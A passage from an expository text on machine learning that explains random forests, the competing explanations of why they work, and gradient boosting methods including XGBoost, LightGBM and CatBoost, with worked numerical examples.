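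The best number of features to draw at each split depends on the data. In a similar experiment on breast cancer data, in which each feature was a random combination of three measurements, drawing one feature per split gave the lowest error. On the larger set of satellite images, the strength of the trees and the correlation between them both kept rising slowly as more features were drawn, and the error fell slightly. When the trees predicted numbers, drawing more features mainly improved the individual trees and raised their correlation only slowly, so the forests needed to draw relatively many features at each split.

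Breiman also invented a problem in which no single feature was much use. It had ten classes, 1,000 yes-or-no features, 1,000 training cases and 4,000 test cases. Even someone who knew all the probabilities behind the data would have misclassified 1.0% of the cases. Naive Bayes, a simple method well suited to such data because it treats the features as independent, misclassified 6.2%. The last column of the table gives the bound, calculated from Breiman's figures.

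| Features per split | Error of average tree | Strength | Correlation | Forest error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.069 | 0.012 | 10.7% | above 100% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.22 | 0.045 | 3.0% | 88% |
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 0.065 | 2.8% | 76% |

With 25 features per split, the average tree was wrong 60% of the time, but the forest was wrong only 2.8% of the time. This is possible because the wrong votes were spread over nine classes. On average, 40% of the trees voted for the right class, and a strength of 0.28 means the most popular wrong class got only about 12% of the votes. With one feature per split, the trees were nearly unrelated but so weak that the error was still falling after 2,500 trees.

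The bound for the best forest was 76%, about 27 times its actual error. The bound is so loose because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which must hold for any distribution of margins, including ones much less favourable than the real one. It is useless for predicting the error here, although it ranks the three forests correctly.

Random features are one of several ways to make trees less alike. Breiman tried adding random noise to the outcomes instead of using bootstrap samples, which improved numerical predictions on most of his eight data sets. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (Hooker and Mentch, 2021) points out that smaller samples also help, provided they are large enough to grow reasonably deep trees. *Exact Finite-Sample Variance Decomposition of Subagging* (2026) reports that forests using smaller samples, with the size calculated for each problem, predict new cases better than standard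 forests.

### Is it only variance reduction?

*The Elements of Statistical Learning* attributes the improvement from bagging and random forests entirely to lower variance. All the trees in a forest come from the same random procedure, so their average has the same expected prediction as any one of them. Bias depends only on the expected prediction, so a forest has the same bias as its trees. This argument is correct, but it compares a forest only with its own randomised trees and does not show whether those trees are more or less biased than the ones in a bagged ensemble.

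Breiman suspected that random forests "act to reduce bias" as well as variance, because his were about as accurate as boosting, which can reduce both. He could not say how they might do so.

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, argue instead that random forests work because they interpolate, meaning that they predict every training case correctly, including the mislabelled ones. Statisticians usually regard interpolation as a sign of overfitting. In a forest, each fully grown tree gives the wrong label to a thin strip around a mislabelled case, but the strip differs from tree to tree. After the trees vote, only a tiny area around the case still has the wrong label.

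They demonstrated this with 400 points in a square, 80 of which were randomly assigned to the minority class. Since position had nothing to do with class, the best rule was to predict the majority class everywhere. A nearest-neighbour classifier did so in 79% of the square and a forest of 500 trees in 94%, although both fitted the noisy points. AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, reached 87%. A heavily pruned tree would have predicted the majority class everywhere, so they also tried 1,000 points whose most likely class depended on whether they were inside a circle. The lowest possible error was 10%, and the forest had an error of about 13%, a pruned tree 18% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 20%. The pruned tree was too simple to follow the circle, and the nearest-neighbour classifier fitted too much of the noise.

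The effect also appeared in real data on spoken vowels. When Wyner and colleagues reversed the labels of 100 training cases, about 2% of the whole data set, the error rose from 9.4% to 10.0% for the random forest and from 10.5% to 12.6% for the nearest-neighbour method.

### Randomness as a restraint

Mentch and Zhou object that this account applies equally well to bagging, so it cannot explain what the random choice of features adds. They also argue that forests that predict numbers do not interpolate, because more than a third of the trees are trained without any given case, and their predictions pull the average away from its observed value. Finally, they argue that if forests succeeded because real data contain little noise, their advantage should disappear in noisy data.

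Mentch and Zhou argue that the random choice instead restrains the model from following the data too closely. They measure this with degrees of freedom,

$$
\text{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i),
$$

where *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the observed outcome of training case *i*, *ŷ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's prediction for it, and σ<sub>ε</sub>² is the variance of the noise. A model that always predicts the overall average has one degree of freedom, and one that copies every outcome has *n*. In their simulations, smaller draws of features gave fewer degrees of freedom for any given limit on the number of leaves.

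Mentch and Zhou then compared bagging with forests that drew a third of the features on four simulated regression problems. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true averages divided by the variance of the noise, from 0.05 to 6, and repeated each comparison 500 times. Forests did better when the data were noisy, but their advantage shrank as the noise decreased, and eventually bagging did better. They also added noise to the outcomes in 15 real data sets, whose true noise was unknown, and the forests' advantage over bagging generally grew.

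In a linear model, random feature selection can act as a restraint by shrinking the coefficients. Suppose a program builds many regressions by adding one feature at a time, each time choosing the best from a random few, and then averages the results. If the features are uncorrelated, a feature's coefficient is the same in every regression that includes it and zero in the rest. A feature that appears in 60% of the regressions therefore ends up with 60% of its full coefficient. Weak features appear less often, so their coefficients shrink more. Lasso and ridge regression, two standard methods for noisy data, also shrink coefficients, but through an explicit penalty.

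### Patterns that greedy trees miss

Liu and Mazumder doubt that fewer degrees of freedom are the whole explanation. They limited the number of leaves in bagged trees until the ensemble had as many degrees of freedom as a random forest. On the problems Mentch and Zhou used, these ensembles did no better than ordinary bagging at any level of noise, while random forests did better than ordinary bagging when the noise was high. Random forests also work well in fields with very little noise, such as signal processing.

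Their alternative starts from the fact that trees grow greedily. In one simulated problem, the outcome rises steadily with feature *X*<sub>1</sub>, which lies between 0 and 1, and drops by 1 wherever *X*<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.6 and 0.65. This band contains about 5% of the cases, and a tree needs two splits on *X*<sub>2</sub> to isolate it. The first of those splits achieves little by itself. With no noise and plenty of data, the best first split on *X*<sub>2</sub> would reduce the squared error per case by 0.004, compared with 0.0625 for splitting *X*<sub>1</sub> in the middle. A greedy tree would therefore split *X*<sub>1</sub> into eight strips before splitting on *X*<sub>2</sub>, and would then have to find the band separately in each strip.

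When a forest draws one of the two features at random for each split, it has to use *X*<sub>2</sub> about half the time, so many trees find the band while they still have plenty of cases. Liu and Mazumder generated 1,000 cases with little noise, trained on half of them and tested on the rest. The test error was 0.046 for bagging and 0.029 for the forest. The forest also had a lower training error, 0.005 compared with 0.007 for bagging, which suggests that the random choice does more than restrain the model.

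They then added two such bands to the problems that Mentch and Zhou had used, and estimated bias and variance from 500 repetitions. With little noise, drawing about a third of the features instead of all of them reduced both bias and variance, but drawing only one raised the bias sharply. Without the bands, or when heavy noise hid them, drawing fewer features reduced variance but always increased bias. Choosing features at random can therefore reduce bias compared with bagging, but in these experiments it did so only when greedy search missed a pattern that was clear in the data.

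### A forest as a weighted average of training outcomes

When a forest predicts a number, its prediction can also be written as a weighted average of the training outcomes. Each tree gives equal weight to the training cases in the leaf that the new case falls into and no weight to the rest, and the forest averages these weights over its trees. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) notes that this view is well established, and that the weights depend on the outcomes because the outcomes determine where the trees split.

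In the first of the two loan trees, the leaf for the young borrower with a higher income contains five people, each with a weight of 1/5. In the second tree, this borrower's leaf contains nine people, each with a weight of 1/9. When the two trees are averaged, the four people in both leaves have weights of about 0.156 each, the defaulter missing from the second tree's data has 0.1, and five older borrowers have about 0.056 each. Two of these ten people defaulted, and their weights of 0.156 and 0.1 add up to the average risk of about 26%.

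Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, use the weights to measure how much a forest smooths. Their measure, the effective number of neighbours, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 5 for the first loan tree, 9 for the second and about 8 for their average. A fully grown tree usually has one training case in each leaf and therefore one effective neighbour. If two such trees place a new case with different training cases, their average has two effective neighbours.

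In their main simulation, with 500 training cases and five features, Curth and colleagues grew full trees without bootstrap sampling. Each forest reproduced the training outcomes exactly, with one effective neighbour for every training case. New cases had more effective neighbours, and the number rose with more trees and with smaller draws of features. Wyner and colleagues had described this pattern of sharp spikes at the training cases and smooth predictions between them. It also appeared, more weakly, in forests whose trees did not fit the training data perfectly, so it does not require exact interpolation.

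The same experiment showed a weakness in degrees of freedom as an explanation. These forests all copied the training outcomes and so had the same degrees of freedom, yet their errors on new cases differed. Degrees of freedom measure only what happens at the training cases. Curth and colleagues conclude that the two explanations do not conflict, since randomness in the trees causes the smoothing between training cases. More smoothing is not always better, because the error first fell as the draws of features became smaller, then rose when the trees became too random.

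Curth and colleagues also removed all the noise from the outcomes. Forests still predicted new cases better than single trees did, so averaging out noisy outcomes cannot be the only benefit of forests. The two methods did equally well when the test cases were identical to the training cases. As they moved the test cases further from the training cases, the forests' advantage grew, then shrank once the test cases were so far away that neither method could predict them well.

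Curth and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a forest can improve on a tree. It reduces the effect of noisy outcomes. It lowers the chance of ending up with a poor model, since many different trees fit the same data and some predict badly. And it can make predictions that no single tree could, because a fully grown tree can only repeat one training outcome while a forest can blend many. To separate the last two, they retrained each model 50 times on the same noise-free data, changing only the random choices, and used the test outcomes to pick the best run. As they added trees, the best run improved and the other runs came closer to it. The improvement in the best run seemed to explain most of the advantage that large random forests had over an ordinary single tree.

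They call that improvement a reduction in bias, but they measure bias from the best model a method could have produced, not from its average prediction. They acknowledge that all three benefits count as lower variance under the usual definition, so their disagreement with the textbook is largely about what to call bias. Liu and Mazumder's finding is of a different kind, because they compare forests with bagging and use the usual definitions.

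### When the random choice helps

*When do Random Forests work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) shows that bias and variance depend on the order in which one averages over training sets and cases. Suppose a model predicts 2 too much for half of all cases and 2 too little for the rest, whatever the training set. Averaging over training sets first gives a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 0. Averaging over cases first cancels the errors, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 4. The total error is the same, but a claim that forests reduce bias or variance means little unless we know the order of averaging.

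Revelas and colleagues first compared forests with bagging in simulations with different levels of noise, averaging the results over training sets. At every level, the random choice of features made the trees less correlated and reduced the variance of the ensemble. It also increased the squared bias in every case but one. Forests predicted better than bagging in noisy data because variance made up most of the avoidable error there, so reducing it mattered more than the added bias. They then kept the noise at a moderate level and varied the features.

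| Change in the data | Larger part of the avoidable error | Usually better |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Variance | Forest |
| More irrelevant features | Bias | Bagging |
| More strongly correlated features | Variance | Forest |
| More extreme feature values | Bias | Bagging |

Irrelevant features do harm because a random draw of features may include no useful ones. If only 5 of 100 features matter, a draw of 33 misses all five about 13% of the time, and a draw of 7 misses them about 69% of the time. Correlation between features can make up for this, since a feature with no effect of its own may still carry information about one that has an effect. When Revelas and colleagues made the features in such data correlated, forests beat bagging again.

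In *Understanding Randomization in Greedy Model Search*, Chen, Klusowski and colleagues (2025) note that the evidence that randomization reduces bias in greedy methods has come mostly from experiments. They give proofs for a simpler case, linear regressions that add one feature at a time, with uncorrelated features and no bootstrap sampling. Suppose three features could explain 4, 3 and 0 units of the variation in the outcome, and each regression may keep only one. The ordinary method always keeps the strongest and leaves 3 units unexplained. If each regression instead chooses from a random two of the three, two-thirds of them keep the strongest feature and one-third keep the second. The averaged model leaves (1/3)² × 4 + (2/3)² × 3 ≈ 1.8 units unexplained, so it fits the training data better.

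Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the averaged model can have a lower training error without more degrees of freedom, and so predict new outcomes for the same inputs better. Lasso and ridge regression cannot do this with uncorrelated features, because a stronger penalty never lowers the training error. Random choice in a greedy search can therefore do more than restrain the model. The proofs do not cover trees, although trees also grow by greedy search.

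These results give no single best number of features to draw. Liu and Mazumder recommend trying many values on held-out data and warn that the common default of a third of the features may be quite unsuitable when many features are irrelevant.

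## Gradient boosting: adding trees that correct the running total

Boosting grows each tree to correct the ones before it, whereas a forest grows its trees independently. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the mid-1990s, does this by changing the weights of the training cases. *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (Gao and Zhou, 2010) gives the steps for two classes, coded as +1 and −1. All cases start with equal weights that add up to 1. In each round, the algorithm grows a tree on the weighted cases and finds ε, the total weight of the cases that the tree misclassifies. The tree gets a vote of size α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), so more accurate trees count for more. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of each misclassified case by *e*<sup>α</sup> and the weight of every other case by *e*<sup>−α</sup>, and rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The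 final classifier is the weighted vote of all the trees.

Suppose the first tree misclassifies two cases out of ten. Then ε is 0.2 and α is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the weights of those two cases double and the other eight weights halve. After rescaling, the two misclassified cases weigh 0.25 each and the others 0.0625 each. The two cases now carry half the total weight, and a second copy of the same tree would do no better than guessing, so the next tree has to be different.

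After several rounds, a case's weight is proportional to *e*<sup>−*yF*</sup>, where *y* is its class and *F* is the running total of the votes. The sum of *e*<sup>−*yF*</sup> over the cases is a measure of error called the exponential loss, and each new tree reduces it. In *Greedy Function Approximation* (1999, journal version 2001), Friedman showed how to add trees that reduce almost any loss. He called the method gradient boosting.

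### Friedman's algorithm

A loss *L*(*y*, *F*) is the penalty for predicting *F* when the outcome is *y*. The algorithm reduces the total loss on the training data as follows.

1. Start with the constant *F*<sub>0</sub> that gives the lowest total loss.
2. For each training case, calculate *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, the negative gradient of the loss. Its sign gives the direction in which the prediction should move, and its size gives how fast the loss would fall.
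3. Grow a small tree that predicts the *r*<sub>*i*</sub> from the features by least squares.
4. In each leaf *R*<sub>*j*</sub> of this tree, find the constant *c*<sub>*j*</sub> that most reduces the loss when added to the current predictions.
5. Multiply these leaf values by the learning rate ν, a number between 0 and 1, and add them to the running total.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are *M* trees.

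In symbols, with *j*(*x*) for the leaf that a case with features *x* falls into, round *m* calculates

$$
r_i=-\left.\frac{\partial L(y_i,F)}{\partial F}\right|_{F=F_{m-1}(x_i)},\qquad
c_j=\arg\min_{c}\sum_{x_i\in R_j}L\big(y_i,F_{m-1}(x_i)+c\big),\qquad
F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\nu\,c_{j(x)} .
$$

The tree in step 3 allows the corrections to apply to new cases. All the training cases in a leaf receive the same correction, and so does any new case that falls into that leaf. If the algorithm instead moved each training prediction separately in the direction of its *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, it would only memorise the training outcomes and would give no prediction for a new case.

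For squared error, *L* = ½(*y* − *F*)², the negative gradient with respect to *F* is the residual, *y* − *F*. The starting constant is the average outcome, each tree fits the current residuals, and each leaf value is the average residual in the leaf. For absolute error, the negative gradient is only the sign of the residual, and each leaf value is the median residual in the leaf. For yes-or-no outcomes, coded 1 and 0, the trees add up to the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the negative gradient is again a residual, the outcome minus the predicted probability *p*.

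Boosting must grow its trees in order because each tree needs the residuals left by the previous one, but several processors can share the work on a single tree.

### Four cases, worked through

Suppose four cases have *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and *y* = 1, 2, 6, 7. The loss is squared error, every tree has one split, and the learning rate is 0.5. The model starts by predicting the average outcome, 4, for every case, so the first residuals are −3, −2, 2 and 3, and their squares add up to 26.

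The best split of these residuals is between 2 and 3, with leaf averages of −2.5 and 2.5. The algorithm adds half of each, which moves the predictions to 2.75 on the left and 5.25 on the right. The new residuals are −1.75, −0.75, 0.75 and 1.75, and their sum of squares is 7.25. The second tree splits in the same place with leaf averages of −1.25 and 1.25, and the sum falls to 2.56.

| Trees | Newest split | Predictions for *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 | Sum of squared errors |
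|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 26 |
| 1 | between 2 and 3 | 2.75, 2.75, 5.25, 5.25 | 7.25 |
| 2 | between 2 and 3 | 2.13, 2.13, 5.88, 5.88 | 2.56 |
| 3 | between 1 and 2 | 1.56, 2.31, 6.06, 6.06 | 1.30 |
| 4 | between 3 and 4 | 1.41, 2.16, 5.91, 6.53 | 0.42 |
| 5 | between 2 and 3 | 1.27, 2.02, 6.05, 6.67 | 0.18 |
| 6 | between 3 and 4 | 1.21, 1.96, 5.99, 6.84 | 0.07 |

The third tree splits elsewhere because the residuals are now −1.125, −0.125, 0.125 and 1.125, with most of the remaining error at the two ends. At full strength, another split in the middle would reduce the sum of squares by 1.56, and a split that isolates either end would reduce it by 1.69. The two end splits tie, and the table shows the left one.

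The third tree also makes one prediction worse, the one for *x* = 2, which was already slightly too high. It rises from 2.13 to 2.31 because this case shares a leaf with *x* = 3 and *x* = 4. Later trees bring it back down. A single tree's correction therefore means little without the running total it was correcting.

### Lower bias from small trees

The best single tree with one split predicts 1.5 for the first two cases and 6.5 for the other two, leaving a squared error of 1. Six boosted trees of the same size reduce it to 0.07. Bagging could not have reliably removed this error, because bagged trees are all fitted to the same outcomes and averaging them keeps their bias. Each boosted tree is fitted to the residuals of the trees before it, so an error that every one-split tree would make stays in the residuals until a later tree removes it.

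Breiman and others argued that voting methods, including AdaBoost, work mainly by reducing variance. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) accept this explanation for bagging but call it at best incomplete for boosting. Boosting can help even when the individual trees have little variance, and in some cases it reduced total error while increasing variance.

This is why boosted trees are usually shallow. A small tree has high bias and low variance, and boosting can correct the bias. A fully grown tree added at full strength would leave nothing to correct, since it would predict the example's values of 1, 2, 6 and 7 exactly. With a learning rate of 0.5, every later tree would repeat the same shape at half the size of the one before. However, AdaBoost has also worked well with large trees. In one experiment by Schapire and his co-authors, 1,000 boosted trees had more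 than two million nodes in total.

Depth also limits which patterns the model can represent. Suppose the outcome is 1 for borrowers who are both under 35 and on a low income, and 0 for everyone else. In a sum of one-split trees, each tree uses only one feature, so a low income must add the same amount to the prediction at every age. With equal numbers of the four kinds of borrower, the best such sum predicts 0.75 for young borrowers with low incomes, 0.25 for those with only one of the two characteristics, and −0.25 for those with neither. Adding more one-split trees cannot improve on this, but a single tree that splits on age and then on income fits the outcomes exactly.

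*Generalized Boosted Models* (Ridgeway, 2024), a guide to a boosting package for the R programming language, describes how tree depth limits the interactions a boosted model can represent. One-split trees add up to an additive model, with a separate curve for each feature that people can plot and read. Trees of depth two can also represent interactions between pairs of features, trees of depth three can represent interactions among three, and so on. Ridgeway says the additive part alone is often enough for a good approximation.

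### When more trees do harm

A boosted model's predictions keep changing as trees are added, whereas a forest's average only gets closer to a fixed value. Each new tree in a boosted model fits the error that remains on the training data, and after a while most of that error is noise.

To see how this happens in the four cases, suppose the true averages are 1.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 6.5, and the remaining differences in the outcomes are noise. The squared distance between the predictions and the true averages starts at 25 and falls to 0.56 after five trees. With the sixth tree it rises to 0.67, although the training error is still falling. If boosting continues until the predictions match the training outcomes, the distance will be 1.

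Ridgeway rejects the common belief that boosting seldom overfits however many trees it uses. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps only as many trees as work best on cases left out of the training. Ridgeway compared ways of choosing that number on 13 data sets. Five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each without a different fifth of the data, and then a sixth on everything, was the most reliable. A single held-out test set took less computation but did considerably worse on some data sets. Using estimates from cases that each tree happened to leave out almost always led to stopping too early.

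A lower learning rate also helps. Each tree then makes only part of its correction, and later trees, fitted to slightly different residuals, make the rest. An unlucky split in one tree therefore has less effect on the total. Friedman tested this using trees with 11 leaves on a simulated problem with 5,000 training cases and ten features. The table gives the lowest error he found for each learning rate with squared-error loss, as a fraction of the error of the best constant prediction.

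| Learning rate | Best number of trees | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 0.34 |
| 0.125 | 146 | 0.32 |
| 0.06 | 326 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 855 | 0.32 |

Reducing the learning rate from 1 to 0.125 cut the error by a third, and lower rates required more trees without reducing the error further. Ridgeway advises setting the rate as low as time and memory allow, usually between 0.001 and 0.01 with 3,000 to 10,000 trees, then choosing the stopping point by cross-validation.

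Subsampling also helps control variance by growing each tree on a random part of the training cases, often half, drawn without replacement, so that the trees depend less on the same individual cases. According to Ridgeway, Friedman later found that this greatly improved predictions and saved time, but Ke, Meng and colleagues (2017) say in *LightGBM* that it usually hurts accuracy. Both may be right for different data, and testing on a held-out set can show whether it helps on a particular problem. Boosting can also draw a random subset of the features, as random forests do. Chen and Guestrin (2016) report in *XGBoost* that their users say sampling features prevents overfitting even better than sampling cases.

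### The second-order step in XGBoost

XGBoost, the software that Chen and Guestrin describe, also builds the control of variance into the choice of splits and leaf values. It approximates the loss near the current prediction by a parabola, using both the slope of the loss for each case, *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, and its curvature, *h*<sub>*i*</sub>, which is how fast the slope changes. Let *G* and *H* be the sums of these over the cases in a leaf. The best leaf value *w*, a score *s* for how much that value reduces the loss, and the gain from splitting a whole group into left and right parts are then

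$$
w=-\frac{G}{H+\lambda},\qquad
s=\frac{G^2}{H+\lambda},\qquad
\text{gain}=\frac{s_{\text{left}}+s_{\text{right}}-s_{\text{whole}}}{2}-\gamma .
$$

The penalty λ shrinks leaf values towards zero, most strongly in leaves with few cases. The penalty γ is added to the loss for each extra leaf, so a split is worthwhile only if it reduces the unpenalised loss by more than γ. For squared error the curvature is 1 for every case, so *H* is the number of cases, and without the penalties the leaf value is the average residual, as in Friedman's algorithm.

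The loan data illustrate this step for a yes-or-no outcome. Half of the twenty borrowers defaulted, so the starting probability is 0.5 and the starting log-odds are 0. The slope, *p* − *y*, is −0.5 for borrowers who defaulted and 0.5 for those who repaid. The curvature, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.25 for everyone. The 12 younger borrowers, nine of whom defaulted, have *G* = −3 and *H* = 3. The eight older ones, one of whom defaulted, have *G* = 3 and *H* = 2. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the leaf values are 0.75 and −1, and the gain is 2.63. Splitting on income would gain 2.57, so the tree splits on age, by as narrow a margin as before. With a learning rate of 0.3, the estimated risk rises from 50% to 56% for the younger group and falls to 43% for the older group. Later trees move these estimates closer to the observed default rates of 75% and 12.5%.

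Friedman had already used curvature to set leaf values in classification, but chose splits by ordinary least squares. XGBoost uses curvature for both, an approach that Chen and Guestrin trace to earlier work by Friedman and two colleagues. *Gradient Boosting With Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees* (2018) describes the second-order approximation as important for fitting well with few trees.

XGBoost also learns where to send cases with missing values. At each split, it tries sending them all left and then all right, and keeps the direction that reduces the loss more.

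### What LightGBM and CatBoost change

Boosting spends most of its time searching for splits, and LightGBM reduces the data to search. It groups each feature's values into a limited number of bins and considers splits only between bins, as some earlier programs did. Ke and colleagues added two other techniques. The first keeps all the cases with large gradients, which the model still predicts badly, and samples from the rest. With 1,000 cases, for example, it might keep the 100 with the largest gradients and draw 100 of the other 900 at random, counting each drawn case nine times so that the 900 keep their full weight.

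The second technique merges features that are rarely non-zero in the same case, such as columns that record whether a text contains particular words. If one feature runs from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 20, LightGBM can add 10 to the non-zero values of the second and store both in one column without mixing them up. With these changes, LightGBM trained up to 20 times as fast as conventional gradient boosting, with almost the same accuracy.

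CatBoost, from the technology company Yandex, addresses a subtler problem. Each leaf value is an average that includes the training cases' own outcomes, so the model fits those outcomes slightly better than it would fit new ones. The next tree therefore fits residuals that are not typical of new cases. In *CatBoost*, Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) call this prediction shift and calculate its size for a simple case with two yes-or-no features, no noise and two one-split trees at full strength. On average, the model underestimates the second feature's effect by a fraction 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of training cases, which is 5% with 21 cases and 0.01% with 10,001.

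CatBoost's remedy, ordered boosting, puts the training cases in random order and calculates each case's residual from a model trained only on the cases before it. Keeping a separate model for every case would take too long, so CatBoost keeps only models trained on the first 2 cases, the first 4, the first 8 and so on. It uses several random orders because, in any one order, the residuals for the early cases come from models trained on very little data.

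The same leak can occur when a program replaces a category with the average outcome of its members. Suppose every borrower in a data set has a different employer, and the program replaces the employer's name with the average default rate of its employees, moved halfway towards 0.5. Each defaulter then gets 0.75 and everyone else gets 0.25, so one split classifies the training data perfectly. But every new borrower whose employer isn't in the data gets 0.5, so the split can't help predict which of them will default. CatBoost uses only earlier cases in the random order to calculate these averages, too.

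In experiments by Prokhorenkova and colleagues, the treatment of categories made much more difference than ordered boosting. Replacing CatBoost's treatment of categories with plain averages raised the log loss, a penalty on predicted probabilities, by between 1.1% and 57% on eight data sets. Switching from ordered to ordinary boosting raised it by at most 3.9% on five of nine data sets and slightly lowered it on the other four. Ordered boosting helped most on two relatively small data sets, as the formula would suggest. CatBoost had a lower log loss than XGBoost and LightGBM on all nine data sets, although on three the differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

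CatBoost's trees also have a different shape, because all nodes at the same level use the same test. A tree six levels deep therefore has 64 leaves but only six tests. Prokhorenkova and colleagues say this makes the trees less prone to overfitting and much faster to use.

### Mislabelled cases

Boosting is vulnerable to errors in the training data because it concentrates on the cases it gets wrong. To measure this, Breiman changed 5% of the training labels at random in nine data sets, repeating the process 50 times. He compared the resulting error on unaltered test cases with the error after training on the correct labels. On the breast cancer data, AdaBoost's error rose by 43% in relative terms, and a random forest's by 2%. AdaBoost normally misclassified about 3% of these cases, so its error rose by roughly 1.4 percentage points.

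Across the nine data sets, the change ranged from 1.6% to 49% for AdaBoost and from −6.6% to 7.9% for the forest. AdaBoost was harmed only a little on some data sets, and on one, about proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*, the forest was harmed slightly more. Breiman's explanation is that trees keep misclassifying a wrongly labelled case, so AdaBoost keeps increasing its weight until the later trees concentrate on such cases, while a forest never concentrates on particular cases.

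The experiment concerns AdaBoost and its exponential loss, but gradient boosting can use losses that respond less strongly to badly misclassified cases. The table compares how much a case influences the next tree under the exponential loss and under the logistic loss, ln(1 + *e*<sup>−2*yF*</sup>), which Friedman used for two classes. The more negative *yF* is, the more confidently the model predicts the wrong class.

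| *yF* | Exponential loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| −2 | 7.4 | 1.96 |
| −3 | 20.1 | 2.00 |

Under the logistic loss, the pull of a single case never exceeds 2, so a mislabelled case cannot dominate the later trees in the same way. But it still pulls in the wrong direction, and with enough trees the model can fit it.

When the outcomes are numbers, squared error has a similar weakness, because a case's influence grows with its residual. Absolute error gives every case the same influence. The Huber loss treats small residuals like squared error and large ones like absolute error. Friedman compared the three on 100 simulated problems, first with normally distributed noise and then with noise that included extreme outliers. With normal noise, squared error was on average 0.2% worse than the best of the three, the Huber loss 0.9% and absolute error 7.4%.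 With outliers, the Huber loss was on average 1.0% worse than the best, absolute error 4.1% and squared error 365%. Squared error is still the default in XGBoost, as *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) notes, though a smooth version of the Huber loss is available.

### Margins and the resistance to overfitting

When the labels are mostly correct, AdaBoost can be hard to overfit. Schapire and colleagues boosted trees on the printed-letters data set. After five trees, the ensemble classified every training case correctly and had a test error of 8.4%. Adding more trees could not reduce the number of training mistakes any further, but by 1,000 trees the test error had fallen to 3.1%, compared with 6.6% for 1,000 bagged trees.

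They think this happened because the votes were still changing. A case's margin is again the right class's lead in the vote, but here the trees' votes differ in size and are scaled to add up to 1. After five trees, 7.7% of the training cases had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 trees none did. Boosting increases these margins because it puts the most weight on the cases with the smallest margins, even when every margin is already positive.

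Schapire and colleagues proved that large margins limit the test error. Leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence, their result for two classes is that for any threshold θ above 0,

$$
\text{test error}\;\lesssim\;\text{share of training cases with margin}\le\theta\;+\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln m\,\ln|\mathcal H|}{m\,\theta^{2}}},
$$

where *m* is the number of training cases and |ℋ| the number of different trees the method could have grown. The number of trees in the ensemble does not appear. The reason is that when a vote is lopsided, a small random sample of the trees will almost always give the same result as all of them, so an ensemble of 1,000 trees can be nearly as simple as one of a few dozen. The bound is too loose to predict actual error rates, as Schapire and colleagues acknowledge.

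The main objection came from Breiman, who in 1999 described arc-gv, a variant of AdaBoost that changes the size of the trees' votes to make the smallest margin as large as possible. Arc-gv produced larger margins than AdaBoost overall, not just in the worst case, but had a higher test error. If margins explained boosting's success, its test error should have been lower.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, reproduced Breiman's result but found that arc-gv's trees were deeper, and so more complex, than AdaBoost's, even though Breiman had given all the trees the same number of leaves. When they repeated the comparison with one-split trees, arc-gv still had the larger smallest margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins overall and a lower test error. This explains Breiman's result fairly well but weakens the theory, because larger margins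 help only if the trees stay equally simple, and the margins of all the cases matter, not just the smallest one.

Breiman also suggested that AdaBoost resists overfitting because in its later rounds it behaves like a random forest. To test this, he ran AdaBoost for 75 rounds, discarded the first 25 sets of case weights, and grew 250 trees, each using a set of weights drawn at random from the remaining 50. Their error on the breast cancer data was 2.94%, compared with 2.91% for AdaBoost. If he was right, extra trees would do no more harm in AdaBoost than in a random forest, but he offered the idea only as a conjecture.

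Margins explain less about gradient boosting. In *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) trained AdaBoost and LightGBM on forest cover data, with trees of the same size. LightGBM had much smaller margins and slightly deeper trees, both of which should have made it predict worse, but its test error was slightly lower. Its margins also shrank as training went on, because most of its later trees barely changed most predictions. If the first tree classifies a case correctly at full strength and the next 99 add nothing, the margin of that case drops from 1 to 0.01, although the model's prediction stays the same. Grønlund and colleagues proved a new bound that allows for near-zero corrections, and it matched the order of the two methods' test errors much better.

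## What can be trained in parallel and what cannot

Extra processors shorten training only if they can work without waiting for one another. Each tree in a forest needs only the training data and its own random draws, so separate processors can grow whole trees independently. For this reason, Breiman called bagging "almost a dream procedure for parallel computing" in his 1996 paper.

### A forest on 50 processors

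Suppose a forest has 500 trees and each takes one minute to grow. One processor needs 500 minutes, or 8 hours and 20 minutes. Fifty processors grow ten trees each and finish in 10 minutes. With 500 processors the forest takes one minute, and adding more saves no time unless several processors share a tree.

Real trees differ in size, which makes the speed-up a little smaller. If one of the 500 trees takes four minutes and starts in the last batch, 49 processors finish after 10 minutes and the last one after 13. The speed-up is about 39 instead of 50. Starting the slow tree first would reduce the total to 11 minutes, but nobody knows beforehand which tree will be slow.

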